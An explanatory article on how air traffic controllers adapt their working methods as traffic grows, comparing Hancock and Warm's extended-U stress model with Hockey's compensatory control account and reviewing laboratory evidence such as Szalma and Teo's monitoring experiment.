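# Performance breakdown in air traffic controllers when their ways of adapting to load run out

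## What does it mean for a controller to run out of ways to adapt?

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft from colliding and keep traffic moving. They watch aircraft on radar or from a tower window and tell pilots by radio where to turn, how high to fly and how fast. When traffic peaks, controllers cope largely by changing how they work. They give each aircraft less time, use simpler solutions and leave out what can wait. But they can run out of such changes to make, and psychologists have long asked what happens to performance then and whether anyone could detect the problem in advance. One answer is Hancock and Warm's 1989 extended-U model of stress, in which performance stays level over a wide range of demand and then drops steeply.

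### The controller's task

A country's airspace is too large for one person to watch, so the authorities divide it into sectors, which are blocks of air with fixed boundaries. One controller, or a pair working side by side, is responsible for the aircraft in each sector. A controller may not simply pass a problem to the next sector. *Chapter 2. General Control*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's manual for controllers, requires them to coordinate with the neighbouring controller before an aircraft crosses the boundary, and to resolve any conflict between it and the other aircraft they are handling before they hand it over. It also puts separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts ahead of every other duty.

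Separation is the minimum distance a controller must keep between any two aircraft. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* generally sets it at 3 nautical miles near airports and 5 en route, with more behind very large aircraft because of the turbulent air they leave. Aircraft may be closer than that horizontally if they are far enough apart vertically, typically 1,000 feet, according to the magazine *Flying*. *Air Traffic Control Specialist Decision Making and Strategic Planning* (D'Arcy and Della Rocco, 2001), a survey based on interviews with 100 American controllers, compares the space reserved around each aircraft to a wide, flat hockey puck. If two pucks overlap, the controller has made an error, even if the aircraft are still miles apart and nobody on board notices anything.

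Work on a single aircraft typically starts when the pilot calls on entering the sector. The controller compares the aircraft's route and altitude with those of the other aircraft, decides whether any two will come too close, and if so tells one pilot to turn, climb, descend or change speed. The pilot reads the instruction back and the controller listens for mistakes. A minute or two later, the controller has to remember to check that the aircraft has followed the instruction. The controller then hands the aircraft over to the next sector.

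All this depends on what controllers call the picture, a working understanding of where all the aircraft are, where they are going and what to do next. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), an American review of the psychology of the job, also includes the traffic about to arrive, the weather and the state of the equipment in the picture. The radar screen shows only part of this, and the controller has to supply the rest. Many of the controllers in D'Arcy and Della Rocco's survey began planning before they took over a position. The 58 who gave a number had an average of 3.5 actions ready by the time they took control.

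### Taskload and workload

Taskload means the demands that the sector places on the controller, such as the number of aircraft and the instructions they need. Workload means the effort the controller needs to meet those demands, which researchers usually measure by self-rating or bodily signals. Twelve airliners in level flight along parallel routes make a much lighter taskload than twelve that climb and descend through one another's paths at different speeds. Either taskload may require little effort from a veteran of the sector and a great deal from a newcomer.

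Controllers can change their load as well as respond to it. Slowing a stream of arrivals now means fewer aircraft to deal with in five minutes, and a quicker way of handling each aircraft reduces the work they all require. For this reason, the National Research Council rejects the comparison of workload to the strain in a metal bar under a weight, where more weight always means more strain.

### A sector filling up

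An airliner might take 12 minutes to cross an en route sector. If 20 aircraft an hour enter early in the morning, about four are inside at any moment, and the controller treats each as a separate problem. When one pilot asks for a short cut, the controller works out how the new route will cross the paths of the other three aircraft, then approves it. Another pilot asks for a higher altitude to save fuel and gets that too. The controller looks 15 minutes ahead, considers more than one way to resolve a possible conflict, and checks afterwards that the solution is working.

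By mid-morning, 45 aircraft enter the sector each hour and about nine are inside it at once. Nine aircraft make 36 pairs that might conflict, compared with six pairs for four aircraft. The controller stops giving short cuts and keeps every aircraft on the standard routes. These routes cross at a few known points, so the controller can watch those points instead of searching the whole sector for conflicts.

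At midday, 75 aircraft enter the sector per hour, and about fifteen are inside at once, which makes 105 pairs. The controller now plans only the next few minutes and applies the same stock solution to every aircraft it fits. He or she rarely checks anything twice and answers "unable" when pilots ask for favours. The controller also puts some entering aircraft into holding patterns, where they fly loops until there is room, and asks the neighbouring sector to keep others back.

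Each of these steps is a load adaptation, a change in working method that lets a person handle more taskload. The example is invented, but its order follows a 1971 simulation summarised by D'Arcy and Della Rocco. In it, the researcher Sperandio saw approach controllers use direct routes in light traffic, then standard routes and more holding patterns in heavy traffic. Standard routes spare the controller from working out how each type of aircraft will perform. Every aircraft becomes, in Sperandio's phrase, "one link in a chain whose characteristics remain stable". As traffic grows, safety remains the top priority, followed closely by a good rate of flow, but the controller gives less and less attention to fuel savings and preferred altitudes.

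None of this breaks the rules. The FAA requires additional services only when the work situation permits, and it lists traffic volume, a crowded radio frequency and workload among the things that may prevent them. "Unable" and "stand by" are standard replies in its manual. When a controller drops these services, the safety record shows no problem.

Controllers adapt to very high workload in different ways. When D'Arcy and Della Rocco asked 100 controllers how it affected their decisions, 12 said they planned more intensively and 8 said they planned less. The most common answer, from 32 controllers, was that they became more conservative, and 9 said they left wider gaps between aircraft. Wider gaps make each mistake less dangerous, but they also reduce the number of aircraft the sector can hold.

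### Margin and breakdown

Suppose the three ways of working in the imagined sector take 90, 60 and 40 seconds of the controller's time per aircraft, and that 40 seconds is the least that is safe. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so this controller can safely handle at most 90 aircraft an hour. Margin is how much more taskload a person could absorb before performance fails, which here is the difference between the current number of aircraft an hour and 90. Utilisation is the share of a person's available time that tasks take up.

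| Aircraft per hour | Method | Seconds per aircraft | Utilisation | Margin (aircraft per hour) | Losses of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Tailored | 90 | 50% | 70 | None |
| 45 | Standard routes | 60 | 75% | 45 | None |
| 75 | Bare essentials | 40 | 83% | 15 | None |

The sector's separation record is the same at midday as at dawn, so it does not show that the margin has shrunk. Utilisation is only a somewhat better guide. Between mid-morning and midday it rises from 75 to 83 per cent while the margin shrinks by two-thirds, because the switch to a less demanding method has absorbed most of the extra traffic. How busy the controller feels could mislead in the same way. The National Research Council assumes that controllers change their strategy to try to keep their effort fairly constant. If that is right, a controller at midday may feel only a little more stretched than two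 hours earlier, despite having much less margin left.

The arithmetic simplifies the job by assuming that controllers do one task at a time, whereas a controller can talk to a pilot while scanning the radar (though not while listening to another controller). It also assumes that aircraft arrive at even intervals. They tend to come in clumps, so trouble would start below 90. Even with both corrections, the controller's margin depends on which less demanding methods are still unused, and neither the traffic count nor the results show that.

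*Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load* (Sperandio, 1978) describes how, for a given task and controller, some procedures take less effort than others. As demand rises, controllers use these procedures more and relax some of the standards they have set for themselves, which puts off overload. Breakdown is the state in which no less demanding procedures are left and the controller can no longer keep up the essential part of the task, whatever the effort or method. A quicker method usually still exists, such as not listening to readbacks, but it is no longer safe, so the limit lies where the less demanding *safe* methods end.

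A breakdown need not produce an accident, or even a recorded error. A controller who has lost the mental picture of the traffic may avoid an error only because the aircraft happen to be flying away from one another. Conversely, a controller with four aircraft and ample spare capacity can misread an altitude and lose separation. Error counts are therefore a poor measure of how often breakdowns occur.

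The limit also depends on other people. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so a controller can hold them back only while the neighbouring sectors have room for them. A colleague can take over part of the work if one is free. Splitting the sector in two helps less than it might seem to because, as the National Research Council points out, smaller sectors require more coordination between controllers and give each controller less time with an aircraft to build up the picture.

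### A steep fall and an unannounced one

People often conflate two claims about overload: that performance falls steeply past some limit, and that it falls without warning.

The first claim concerns the shape of the curve when performance is plotted against taskload. In an abrupt breakdown, performance barely changes over a range of taskload, then falls sharply after a small further increase. In a gradual decline, which engineers call graceful degradation, performance falls roughly in step with rising taskload. The second claim concerns what someone could have noticed beforehand, which cannot be determined from the curve alone.

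A steep fall in performance can be easier to see coming than a slow decline. Suppose performance in the imagined sector collapses at 91 aircraft an hour. For an hour before that, everyone within earshot may have heard the controller refusing requests and sending aircraft into holding patterns, and a supervisor with staff to spare could have put a second person on the sector. But a controller who tires over a long session may let the gaps between aircraft shrink from 9 miles to 7 and then to 6. Those gaps are all legal and set off no alarm, so the first event anyone records is a gap of less than 5 miles.

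The amount of notice also depends on how fast the taskload rises. If a controller has a margin of 15 aircraft an hour and traffic grows by 5 an hour every ten minutes, the controller reaches the limit in half an hour. If a thunderstorm closes the next sector and sends over another 20 an hour at once, the controller passes the limit immediately. The curve is the same in both cases, so finding a steep curve in an experiment shows that performance drops sharply, but not how much notice there is. To find that out, researchers have to record something besides the main result, which stays level until the fall, and then ask whether anyone in the room could have used it as a warning.

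### What counts as a warning

A warning is a sign of approaching breakdown that someone able to act can see early enough to act on. A sign does not work as a warning if nobody sees it, if it comes too late, or if the person who sees it has no power to act.

Refused requests are a sign only if they become more common as the limit approaches. If a controller turns down as many at 50 aircraft an hour as at 85, a supervisor can't use the refusals to judge how close the limit is. The controller is best placed to notice most signs, but noticing takes attention, which is scarce by then, so somebody else may have to notice them. Even when everyone agrees on the danger, they may be unable to act. Three of the controllers in D'Arcy and Della Rocco's survey complained that sometimes nobody was available to help.

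The easiest part to overlook is that remedies take time to work. Sixteen of the same 100 controllers said that one must learn to ask for help before it is too late. A radar controller, for instance, has to call for an assistant while they still have enough attention left to brief one. In the imagined sector, even if neighbouring sectors hold back all new aircraft, the fifteen already inside need up to 12 minutes to leave, and about half are still there after six. A sign that appears two minutes before the limit comes too late for that remedy, but it might leave enough time for help from a colleague who already knows the traffic and doesn't need a briefing. The same sign may therefore be useful only in a well-staffed control room.

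## What does the extended-U model claim?

Hancock and Warm proposed the extended-U model to replace an older curve that still appears in introductory psychology textbooks. On the older curve, performance improves as arousal or stress rises, peaks at a moderate level and then declines, forming an upside-down U. If this were true of air traffic control, each controller would have one best amount of traffic, and every additional aircraft would make the results a little worse. Controllers whose results stay good from light to heavy traffic don't fit that curve well.

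### The inverted U

The inverted U goes back to a 1908 experiment on mice. Staal's *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance* (2004), a review for NASA, describes how Yerkes and Dodson trained mice to choose a white doorway over a black one by giving them an electric shock for the wrong choice. They varied the strength of the shock and counted how many attempts the mice needed to learn. On an easy version of the task, performance improved steadily as the shocks got stronger. On harder versions, moderate shocks worked best and the strongest ones impaired performance, according to *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships*, a review that defends the finding.

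Yerkes and Dodson never measured how aroused or stressed the mice were. According to Staal, psychologists did not pursue the result for about half a century, until Broadhurst found a similar curve in rats swimming under water and gave it the status of a law. Later authors labelled the horizontal axis arousal, motivation, anxiety or stress, as if these were the same, and often didn't specify the task or stressor.

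Hancock and Ganey (2003) called for this law to be abandoned in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*. They pointed out that the 1908 report dealt with animals learning under compulsion, which has little to do with people working under stress, but they objected mainly to the idea of a single level of arousal and to the curve itself.

In 1963 Broadbent reported that heat, noise and lost sleep affect performance differently. Lost sleep reduced people's speed but not their accuracy, whereas noise and heat reduced only their accuracy, noise late in the task and heat early. Under arousal theory, all three should have much the same effect, because every stressor acts through one general level of activation, which runs from sleep to high alert. Hancock and Warm came to agree with Broadbent that each stressor has its own pattern of effects and that perhaps no single mechanism explains them all.

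Evidence for the inverted U is mixed. Staal describes studies that found straight declines, flat lines, lopsided humps and even U-shaped curves. In 1996, Westman and Eden tested the inverted U against a straight decline, and their results supported the decline. Landers had objected in 1980 that the inverted U describes a shape without explaining what produces it. It is also hard to refute because, unless researchers measure arousal directly, they can explain any improvement by placing people to the left of the peak and any decline by placing them to the right.

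The law still has some support. *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives* cites replications in cats, rats and people, although the reviews that Staal cites found repeated failures to replicate it in animals. *From law to folklore*, a critical history of the law's use in management, judges the evidence inadequate and considers how much of the law's popularity is due to its simple graph. Some tasks probably do produce a hump-shaped curve, but that falls far short of establishing a general law of how people perform under load.

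### The task as a source of stress

Hancock and Warm (1989), in *A dynamic model of stress and sustained attention*, started from jobs in which people must pay attention for long periods. Research on stress had mostly examined how conditions such as heat, noise or vibration affected people doing a task. Hancock and Warm treated the task itself as the main source of stress. On this view, a controller's main source of stress is the traffic, and a stuffy room or a noisy colleague adds to it.

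*Spatial and temporal task characteristics as stress* (Szalma and Teo, 2012) explains the three elements of the model, which Hancock and Warm call the trinity of stress. Input is everything the surroundings and the task demand of a person, including taskload, and an observer could describe it without looking at the person. Adaptation is the general human response, such as releasing stress hormones, sizing up the situation and trying to cope. Output is what a particular person does and feels, which depends on skill, temperament and choice of strategy. Two controllers with identical traffic have the same input, and both of their bodies will respond to it, but one may start holding aircraft early while the other talks faster.

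The model plots performance against demand, which runs from far too little on the left to far too much on the right. The curve resembles an inverted U with a wide, flat top and steep sides. Hancock and Warm divide the graph into nested zones, each with a threshold on both sides.

The normative zone is at the centre of the model, where demand can rise and fall without the person having to do anything special. In the rest of the comfort zone, the work takes effort, but the effort isn't unpleasant, and performance may even improve because the person is concentrating harder. Once demand crosses the comfort threshold, the person reports more workload and stress but maintains performance. At the psychological threshold, the person no longer has enough attention to meet the demand, and performance falls despite any extra effort. The physiological threshold is further out, where the body fails. For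 instance, the person may lose consciousness or become unable to regulate body temperature in prolonged heat. Traffic overload concerns the psychological threshold, which corresponds to the start of breakdown in the model.

Hancock and Warm count the loss of comfort as a kind of instability, even though performance is still good and a tired controller with a clean record has adapted successfully by any ordinary standard. Szalma and Teo justify this by assuming that living things tend towards states that use little energy. On their account, a person who holds performance steady through constant extra effort is drawing on reserves, and becomes more vulnerable to failure as those reserves shrink.

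The left side of the graph represents too little demand. Hancock and Warm thought that too little stimulation could impair performance, just as cold impairs it as well as heat. The National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997) describes a mechanism that would apply at both extremes, in which people use up mental resources resisting the unsuitable condition and have fewer left for the task. A controller with two aircraft at four in the morning might spend much of the available effort on staying alert. According to Szalma and Teo, direct evidence for this side of the curve was still lacking in 2012 for complex mental tasks, though the case for the right side doesn't depend on that evidence.

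### Rate and structure

In the extended-U model, Hancock and Warm divide the demands of a task into information rate and information structure. Rate concerns timing, including how often events occur, how long each one lasts and how long the person has been working. Structure concerns how the task is laid out in space and what that layout means to the person. In a control sector, the rate goes up when pilots call more often. The structure becomes more demanding when the same number of aircraft climb and descend through one another's paths.

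With two dimensions, the flat-topped curve becomes a flat-topped hill, and a person can approach the edge from several directions. Some of the ways controllers adapt to load correspond to these dimensions. Putting arrivals into a holding pattern slows the rate at which new problems reach the controller, and standard routes simplify the structure. Hancock and Warm expected the dimensions to interact, so a faster rate should do more harm when the structure is already difficult. If so, someone would need to know how the routes crossed, as well as the number of aircraft per hour, to judge how close a controller is to the edge.

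In 1993, Hancock and Caird applied a similar idea to workload, proposing that it rises when a goal seems further away or the time left to act gets shorter. In their experiment, people clicked on a sequence of shrinking circles on a screen. As the sequences grew longer and the circles shrank faster, people reported more workload and performed worse, much as Hancock and Caird had expected. However, they did not analyse how workload and performance changed relative to each other, so the experiment provides little evidence about the order of the thresholds.

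### Predictions that could fail

The extended-U model could be as hard to refute as the older inverted-U model unless its supporters specify which findings would count against it. Its most basic prediction is a plateau, where performance should barely change over a wide range of taskload. If performance declined steadily from the first few extra aircraft, the model would be wrong for that task. Hancock (2009), in *Performance on the Very Edge*, restated the idea as a threshold model, in which performance stays relatively stable up to a critical point, and contrasted it with the graceful degradation of the traditional curves.

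The nested zones also imply that, as taskload rises, people should report more workload and stress before their performance begins to fall. A task on which performance fell first, or both changed together, would count against the nesting.

The change at each threshold should be steep, for comfort as well as performance. Workload ratings should therefore stay fairly level and then climb sharply. A slow, even rise in the ratings would be evidence against the model even if performance later collapsed.

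Hancock and Warm also argued that the boundaries may be "catastrophe cusps", a term from the mathematics of sudden jumps. At a cusp, performance would jump from good to bad however small the increases in taskload, whereas on a steep but continuous slope, small enough increases would produce levels in between. Since Hancock and Warm left both possibilities open, evidence of a continuous slope would rule out the cusps without refuting the rest of the model.

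Szalma and Teo's own experiment supported only some of these predictions. As they acknowledge, information processing is hard to quantify, so nobody can yet calculate where a threshold should lie, and almost any flat result is open to dispute. Doohan, Stewart and colleagues (2022), in *Modified Stroop task performance when wearing protective clothing in the heat*, tested a close relative of the extended-U, the maximal adaptability model, on young, fit men. The men's performance on a task that required them to hold back automatic responses did not change as their core body temperature rose to 39 °C, and Doohan and colleagues concluded that it did not follow the shape the model proposes. But performance would also stay flat up to 39 °C if the plateau ended at 40 °C. Hancock (2022), in *In defense of the maximal adaptability model*, replied in the same journal a few months later. A convincing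 test has to start at a level people find comfortable and continue until they fail, so that neither side can say the experiment covered the wrong part of the curve.

### Discomfort before failure

If Hancock and Warm are right about the order of the thresholds, a controller feels strained before performance falls. Suppose the controller in the imagined sector, whose safe limit is 90 aircraft an hour, begins to feel strained at 70. If the hourly rate rises by 5 every ten minutes, the strain starts 40 minutes before traffic reaches the limit.

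A supervisor can detect this discomfort only by asking the controller or taking a physiological measurement. It may also be a poor guide to how close the controller is to the limit. The model predicts that discomfort rises sharply at the threshold of the comfort zone. That would make it easy to tell that the controller had left the zone, but would not by itself show whether the limit was 20 aircraft away or two. A rating that rose slowly and steadily would be more useful for judging how much room was left, although it would fit the model less well.

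Load adaptation could shorten the warning further. If controllers do change methods to keep their effort fairly constant, each change lets them handle more traffic before they feel strained. Suppose that switching to bare essentials raises the point of strain from 70 to 85 aircraft an hour, while the safe limit stays at 90. Discomfort would still come before failure, as Hancock and Warm predict, but the gap would shrink from 20 aircraft an hour to 5. With traffic growing at the same rate as before, controllers would go from first discomfort to failure in ten minutes.

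### Hockey's rival account

The psychologist Hockey offered a different explanation, the compensatory control model, in 1997. In his view, people monitor how well they are meeting their goals and adjust their effort, which has negative effects on other parts of the system. When demand rises, they put in more effort to protect the goal that matters most to them, so the main result stays good while the negative effects build up elsewhere.

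Hockey calls these hidden effects latent decrements. A controller may still keep every aircraft separated but be working much harder, have less capacity left for an emergency and neglect secondary tasks, such as checking that an earlier solution is still working. Hancock and Warm's model has a zone that covers much the same state, in which people are no longer comfortable but their performance has not yet dropped. Szalma and Teo match the two accounts zone by zone.

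Hockey gives more weight to choice. A person who is coping well is engaged, which means making an effort without distress. As demand grows, the person may go into strain, keeping performance up through effort with distress. Or the person may disengage, which means trying less hard, accepting worse results and feeling less distress. Two people with the same capacity and the same taskload could therefore perform quite differently, depending on how much they valued the goal. Controllers have strong reasons to keep trying, because aircraft must be dealt with promptly, so one would expect more strain than disengagement among them. A student doing a dull laboratory task for course credit has much less reason to persist.

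The sharpest disagreement is over what happens when effort is no longer enough. Hockey expects performance to decline gradually, whereas Hancock and Warm expect it to fall steeply. The table below uses invented figures to show what each account could look like in the imagined sector. Performance is the percentage of instructions that the controller gives on time.

| Aircraft per hour | On time if the extended-U is right | On time if Hockey is right |
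|---|---|---|
| 75 | 99% | 99% |
| 85 | 99% | 97% |
| 90 | 98% | 94% |
| 95 | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | 35% | 85% |

At 75 aircraft an hour the two accounts can't be distinguished, because in both of them extra effort protects performance. At 90 the difference is still only four percentage points. On Hockey's curve, those few late instructions are an early sign of breakdown, and a supervisor who noticed them could hold back traffic while the controller was still giving most instructions on time. On the extended-U curve, late instructions hardly increase before performance collapses, so the supervisor would have to rely on the controller's discomfort or some other effect of the effort to keep up.

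Averages can make the two accounts look alike. Ten controllers might each drop from 99 to 40 per cent on time at a single point, the first at 86 aircraft an hour, the next at 87 and so on up to 95. The group average would then fall steadily, by about six percentage points with each extra aircraft, even though each controller's performance dropped suddenly. Szalma and Teo acknowledge that a gradual average could hide such individual differences, although they saw no such pattern when they inspected their own data. Researchers therefore have to examine each person's performance separately to decide between Hockey's account and the extended-U model.

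### Performance against workload

Because both accounts involve hidden strain, researchers often plot how performance and workload change together. *The Workload and Performance Relationship in the Real World* (Oron-Gilad, Szalma and colleagues, 2008) sets out the possible combinations in a table, using terms that Hancock introduced. In an association, both measures point to the same change in demand, usually with performance getting worse as workload rises. In a dissociation, they point to opposite changes, and in an insensitivity, one measure changes while the other stays level. The table also lists what each combination may mean, largely following Szalma and Teo.

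| | Performance falls | Performance stays level | Performance improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Workload rises** | Association: effort no longer covers the demand | Performance insensitivity: extra effort is protecting the result | Dissociation: extra effort is paying off |
| **Workload stays level** | Workload insensitivity: the person hasn't noticed the decline, or the rating is already at its maximum | No change | Workload insensitivity: the person has gained skill and is trying as hard as before |
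| **Workload falls** | Dissociation: the person has given up | Performance insensitivity: the person has gained skill and is easing off | Association: the task has become easier |

Oron-Gilad and colleagues also used the extended-U to predict how workload ratings and performance should change together as demand changes. In the middle of the plateau, neither should change. Past the middle, workload should rise while performance stays level, which is the most important combination for warning. Performance should then fall as workload continues to rise. Once the ratings reach their maximum, they stay there while performance keeps falling. In another region both fall, which looks like Hockey's disengagement. A supervisor who saw only the ratings there might think the controller had recovered.

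The same researchers looked for these combinations outside the laboratory, in a night-time firearms exercise for American police officers. Sixty-two officers completed four shooting tasks and rated their workload after each one. They hit the target with 76 per cent of shots in a basic warm-up, 66 per cent in a task with a flashlight and 58 per cent when they had to run from barrel to barrel, firing at a new target each time. Workload rose as accuracy fell across these three tasks, a pattern called an association. The fourth task used small metal targets under the flashing lights of a police car, which officers hit with 62 per cent of shots. With this task the researchers found insensitivities, in which workload rose but accuracy stayed level.

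The exercise shows that ratings can reveal strain in real training that does not appear in the score. It can't show where a threshold lies, because the tasks, which the police trainers had designed, differed in movement, lighting, target size and familiarity at once. Accuracy on the metal targets also did not correlate with accuracy on any other task. To find a threshold, a researcher would have to increase the demand of one task step by step.

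Workload ratings are also imperfect measures. People usually give them after the event and sum up several minutes, whereas performance can go wrong in seconds, so the two may seem to disagree just because they cover different periods. *What do subjective workload scales really measure* (2019) argues that a single rating may reflect several distinct things, and that using invalid measures puts operators and the people who depend on them at risk. *Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?* (Yeh and Wickens, 1984) reports three experiments in which people's ratings depended mainly on how many tasks they were doing at once, and reflected competition between those tasks less well than their performance did. A controller who has to listen to a pilot and a colleague at the same moment may therefore miss part of a message without rating the workload much higher. Performance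 would then suffer before comfort did, but the extended-U can give early warning only if comfort suffers first.

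## Do laboratory experiments show a sudden fall?

In a laboratory, researchers can raise the demand on people until they fail, which no one would allow in a control room. Few have done this to test the extended-U model. Szalma and Teo ran one of the most direct tests, using a monitoring task much simpler than air traffic control, and found one steep fall among several gentler declines. Guastello, a psychologist at Marquette University, and several groups of colleagues used statistical methods and reported sudden changes more often, but on weaker evidence.

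### Up to eight numbers at a time

Szalma and Teo recruited 318 psychology students, who took part for course credit. Two-digit numbers appeared on a screen, and the students had to press the space bar whenever the two digits were the same or differed by one, as in 99 or 54. The screen had eight cells in two separate squares of four, and students watched one, two, four or all eight cells. The numbers stayed on screen for 2.5 seconds, the shortest time in which people in a pilot study could scan all eight cells.

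The number of cells, which Szalma and Teo call displays, represented information structure, and the pace represented information rate. New numbers appeared 8, 12, 16 or 20 times a minute. Each student worked at one pace but did all four display conditions, for 12 minutes each, in an order that varied between students. The first three minutes of each condition were practice. After each condition, students filled in NASA's Task Load Index, which scores workload from 0 to 100, and a questionnaire about stress.

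The table shows the percentage of targets that the students detected.

| Numbers per minute | 1 display | 2 displays | 4 displays | 8 displays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | 89% | 87% | 55% |
| 12 | 93% | 88% | 75% | 51% |
| 16 | 90% | 86% | 74% | 49% |
| 20 | 88% | 76% | 63% | 28% |

With one display, detection declined slowly and evenly as the pace rose. With eight displays, it fell from 55 to 49 per cent over the three slower paces and then dropped to 28 per cent at the fastest pace. Szalma and Teo count only this last drop as the precipitous fall that the extended-U model predicts.

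In the model, though, performance drops from a plateau where people are doing well. Students with eight displays missed almost half the targets even at the slowest pace, and a controller who missed half the conflicts in a sector would already have broken down.

The top row of the table looks more like the model's curve. At the slowest pace, detection stayed between 87 and 95 per cent with up to four displays, then fell to 55 per cent with eight. But that last step added four displays at once and was the only one that made students look back and forth between the two squares. Szalma and Teo doubt that the gap between the squares explains the whole fall, partly because response times rose linearly with the number of displays.

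### How the predictions fared

More demand led to worse detection, higher workload and more distress. As Hancock and Warm had expected, pace and number of displays amplified each other's effects, but only on performance. Going from the slowest pace to the fastest reduced detection by 7 percentage points with one display and by 27 with eight. In the ratings of workload and distress, the two effects simply added together.

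The model predicted the shape of the curves less well. Only accuracy fell steeply, and only with eight displays. Workload and distress rose gradually, which fits Hockey's account better than Hancock and Warm's. The results also did not support the prediction that, as demand increases, people lose comfort before their performance drops.

The experiment seems to have covered the range from comfort to failure. In the easiest condition, students found 95 per cent of the targets, gave false alarms to only 1 per cent of the other numbers and rated their workload at 23 out of 100. In the hardest, they found 28 per cent of the targets and rated their workload at 56. Szalma and Teo therefore reject one possible defence of the model, that even the easiest condition was hard enough to push every student past both thresholds.

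Performance also declined slightly at the lowest levels of demand, where the model has a plateau. Szalma and Teo suggest that the width of each zone depends on the task and may shrink almost to zero. That would reconcile the model with this result, but the model would then predict very little, because its plateau could be any width or missing altogether.

### Discomfort as an early sign

If discomfort gave early warning of a steep fall, the ratings should have changed noticeably before detection collapsed. This is what happened with eight displays:

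| Numbers per minute | Targets detected | Median response time | Workload (0–100) | Distress (0–35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 55% | 2.05 seconds | 53 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 51% | 1.93 seconds | 51 | 8.5 |
| 16 | 49% | 1.72 seconds | 52 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 28% | 1.62 seconds | 56 | 9.0 |

At 20 numbers a minute, detection was 21 percentage points lower than at 16, while workload was only 4 points higher and distress was slightly lower. A supervisor who stepped in whenever the workload rating passed 50 would have stepped in at all four paces, and couldn't have told from the rating whether a student was finding half the targets or a quarter of them.

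The workload ratings were more useful when the number of displays changed. At the slowest pace, going from two displays to four lowered detection by only 2 points but raised workload from 30 to 34, a small example of strain increasing while performance stays nearly steady. With eight displays, workload jumped to 53, but detection collapsed at the same step, so the large rise in the ratings came too late to be a warning.

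The experiment's design may make ratings look like a poorer measure of workload than they are. Each student experienced all four numbers of displays but only one pace, so students at 20 numbers a minute had no slower pace to compare it with. The number of displays accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in workload ratings, and pace for only 0.5 per cent. Someone who experienced an increase in pace might notice it much more. The students also gave their ratings after each condition ended, so nobody knows whether they felt strained a few minutes before they began to miss targets.

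Another experiment gives further reason for caution. Guastello, Shircel and colleagues (2015), in *Individual Differences in the Experience of Cognitive Workload*, had 141 students work on a jigsaw puzzle for 90 minutes while watching a simulated security camera for intruders. Workload ratings helped to predict how well the students did on the puzzle, but not how well they spotted intruders, which is the task closer to a controller's work.

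### When more effort stops helping

Szalma and Teo explain the drop at the fastest pace with a distinction that Norman and Bobrow drew in 1975. Performance is resource-limited when more effort would improve it, and data-limited when more effort wouldn't help because the quality of the information sets the limit. A controller who half-hears a pilot while talking to a colleague could do better by concentrating on the radio. But if two pilots transmit at once and drown each other out, concentrating harder won't recover the words.

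Norman and Bobrow argued that speed and accuracy show which limit applies. People are resource-limited if they can gain accuracy by slowing down, or speed by accepting more errors, because they are still deciding how to spend their effort. They are data-limited if both speed and accuracy get worse whatever they do.

By this test, adding displays made the task data-limited. At the slowest pace, going from one display to eight raised the median response time from 1.14 to 2.05 seconds and students' ratings of their own effort from 33 to 67, yet the students found far fewer targets. Szalma and Teo attribute the slower responses to the time it takes to look from one display to the next, which effort can't remove.

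When the pace rose, students responded faster. With eight displays, their median response time fell by a third of a second as the pace rose from 8 to 16 numbers a minute, while their detection rate fell by only 6 points. At 20 a minute they were faster still, but detection collapsed. Szalma and Teo conclude that favouring speed reduced accuracy only slightly until the pace passed a threshold. They also calculated throughput, the number of correct detections divided by total response time. Across all display conditions, it peaked at about 16 numbers a minute and then declined.

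Responding faster is a simple way to adapt to load, and it may have kept the students' results almost level until going any faster no longer helped. Response times alone would have shown steady improvement, even during the collapse.

One problem with this explanation is that the response times come only from targets that the students found. New numbers arrived every 7.5 seconds at the slowest pace but every 3 seconds at the fastest, which left less time for a late answer. If students who would have answered late missed those targets instead, the median response time would fall even if nobody had sped up.

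It is also unclear whether the fastest pace made the task data-limited. The numbers stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds at every pace, so the information about each target was as good at 20 sets a minute as at 8. But the blank interval between sets shrank from 5 seconds to half a second, so students may have run out of time to finish with one set before the next appeared. The results look the same in both cases, because nobody can directly measure how much effort a person has left.

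### Rare targets and inexperienced students

Szalma and Teo kept the number of targets at ten in every three minutes at every pace, so targets made up 42 per cent of the presentations at the slowest pace but only 17 per cent at the fastest. In visual search studies, people miss more targets when targets are rare, so some of the decline may be due to rarity rather than speed. Szalma and Teo acknowledge this, but cite an earlier review which found that a faster pace reduces detection even when targets are equally common.

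The rarity of targets is also a poor explanation for the steep part of the curve. The share of numbers that were targets fell most between 8 and 12 numbers a minute, from 42 to 28 per cent, and least between 16 and 20, from 21 to 17 per cent. With eight displays, however, detection fell by 4 points between 8 and 12 numbers a minute and by 21 points between 16 and 20.

The use of students matters more when applying the results to air traffic control. They were beginners with a few minutes' practice, and they had almost no way to change the task. They could respond faster or pay less attention to some of the displays, but they had no equivalent of a controller's options to put aircraft into a holding pattern, ask a neighbouring controller to hold some back, or use a standard solution. If a plateau depends on having less demanding methods in reserve, a task that offers few of them should produce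 a narrow one. The weak plateau in this experiment is therefore limited evidence against a wide one in experienced controllers.

Szalma and Teo also tested widely spaced levels of demand, with nothing between 16 and 20 numbers a minute or between four displays and eight. With eight displays, performance could have dropped all at once at 17 numbers a minute or declined evenly from 16 to 20, and the table would look the same. The results are therefore consistent with both a very steep slope and the sudden jumps that Hancock and Warm called catastrophe cusps. The police shooting exercise can't settle this either.

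### What an average can hide

Szalma and Teo inspected the individual results and saw no sign of sudden drops at different points that averaging had smoothed out. But each student worked at only one pace, so no student's results could show what happened as the pace increased. The fall from 49 to 28 per cent is a difference between two groups of about 80 people.

The spread of scores within the faster group suggests, indirectly, that most of its students did badly, rather than that a few failed completely and lowered the average. If some had found no targets and the rest had found 49 per cent, like the group at 16 a minute, an average of 28 per cent would require a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of at least 24 points, but the actual figure was 12.

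Averages can also make people's limits look more alike than they are. Three students whose limits were 17, 18 and 19 numbers a minute would all cope at 16 and all fail at 20. A graph of their average performance would show one steep fall, as if they all had the same limit. A supervisor who relied on it might give a controller more traffic than that person could handle.

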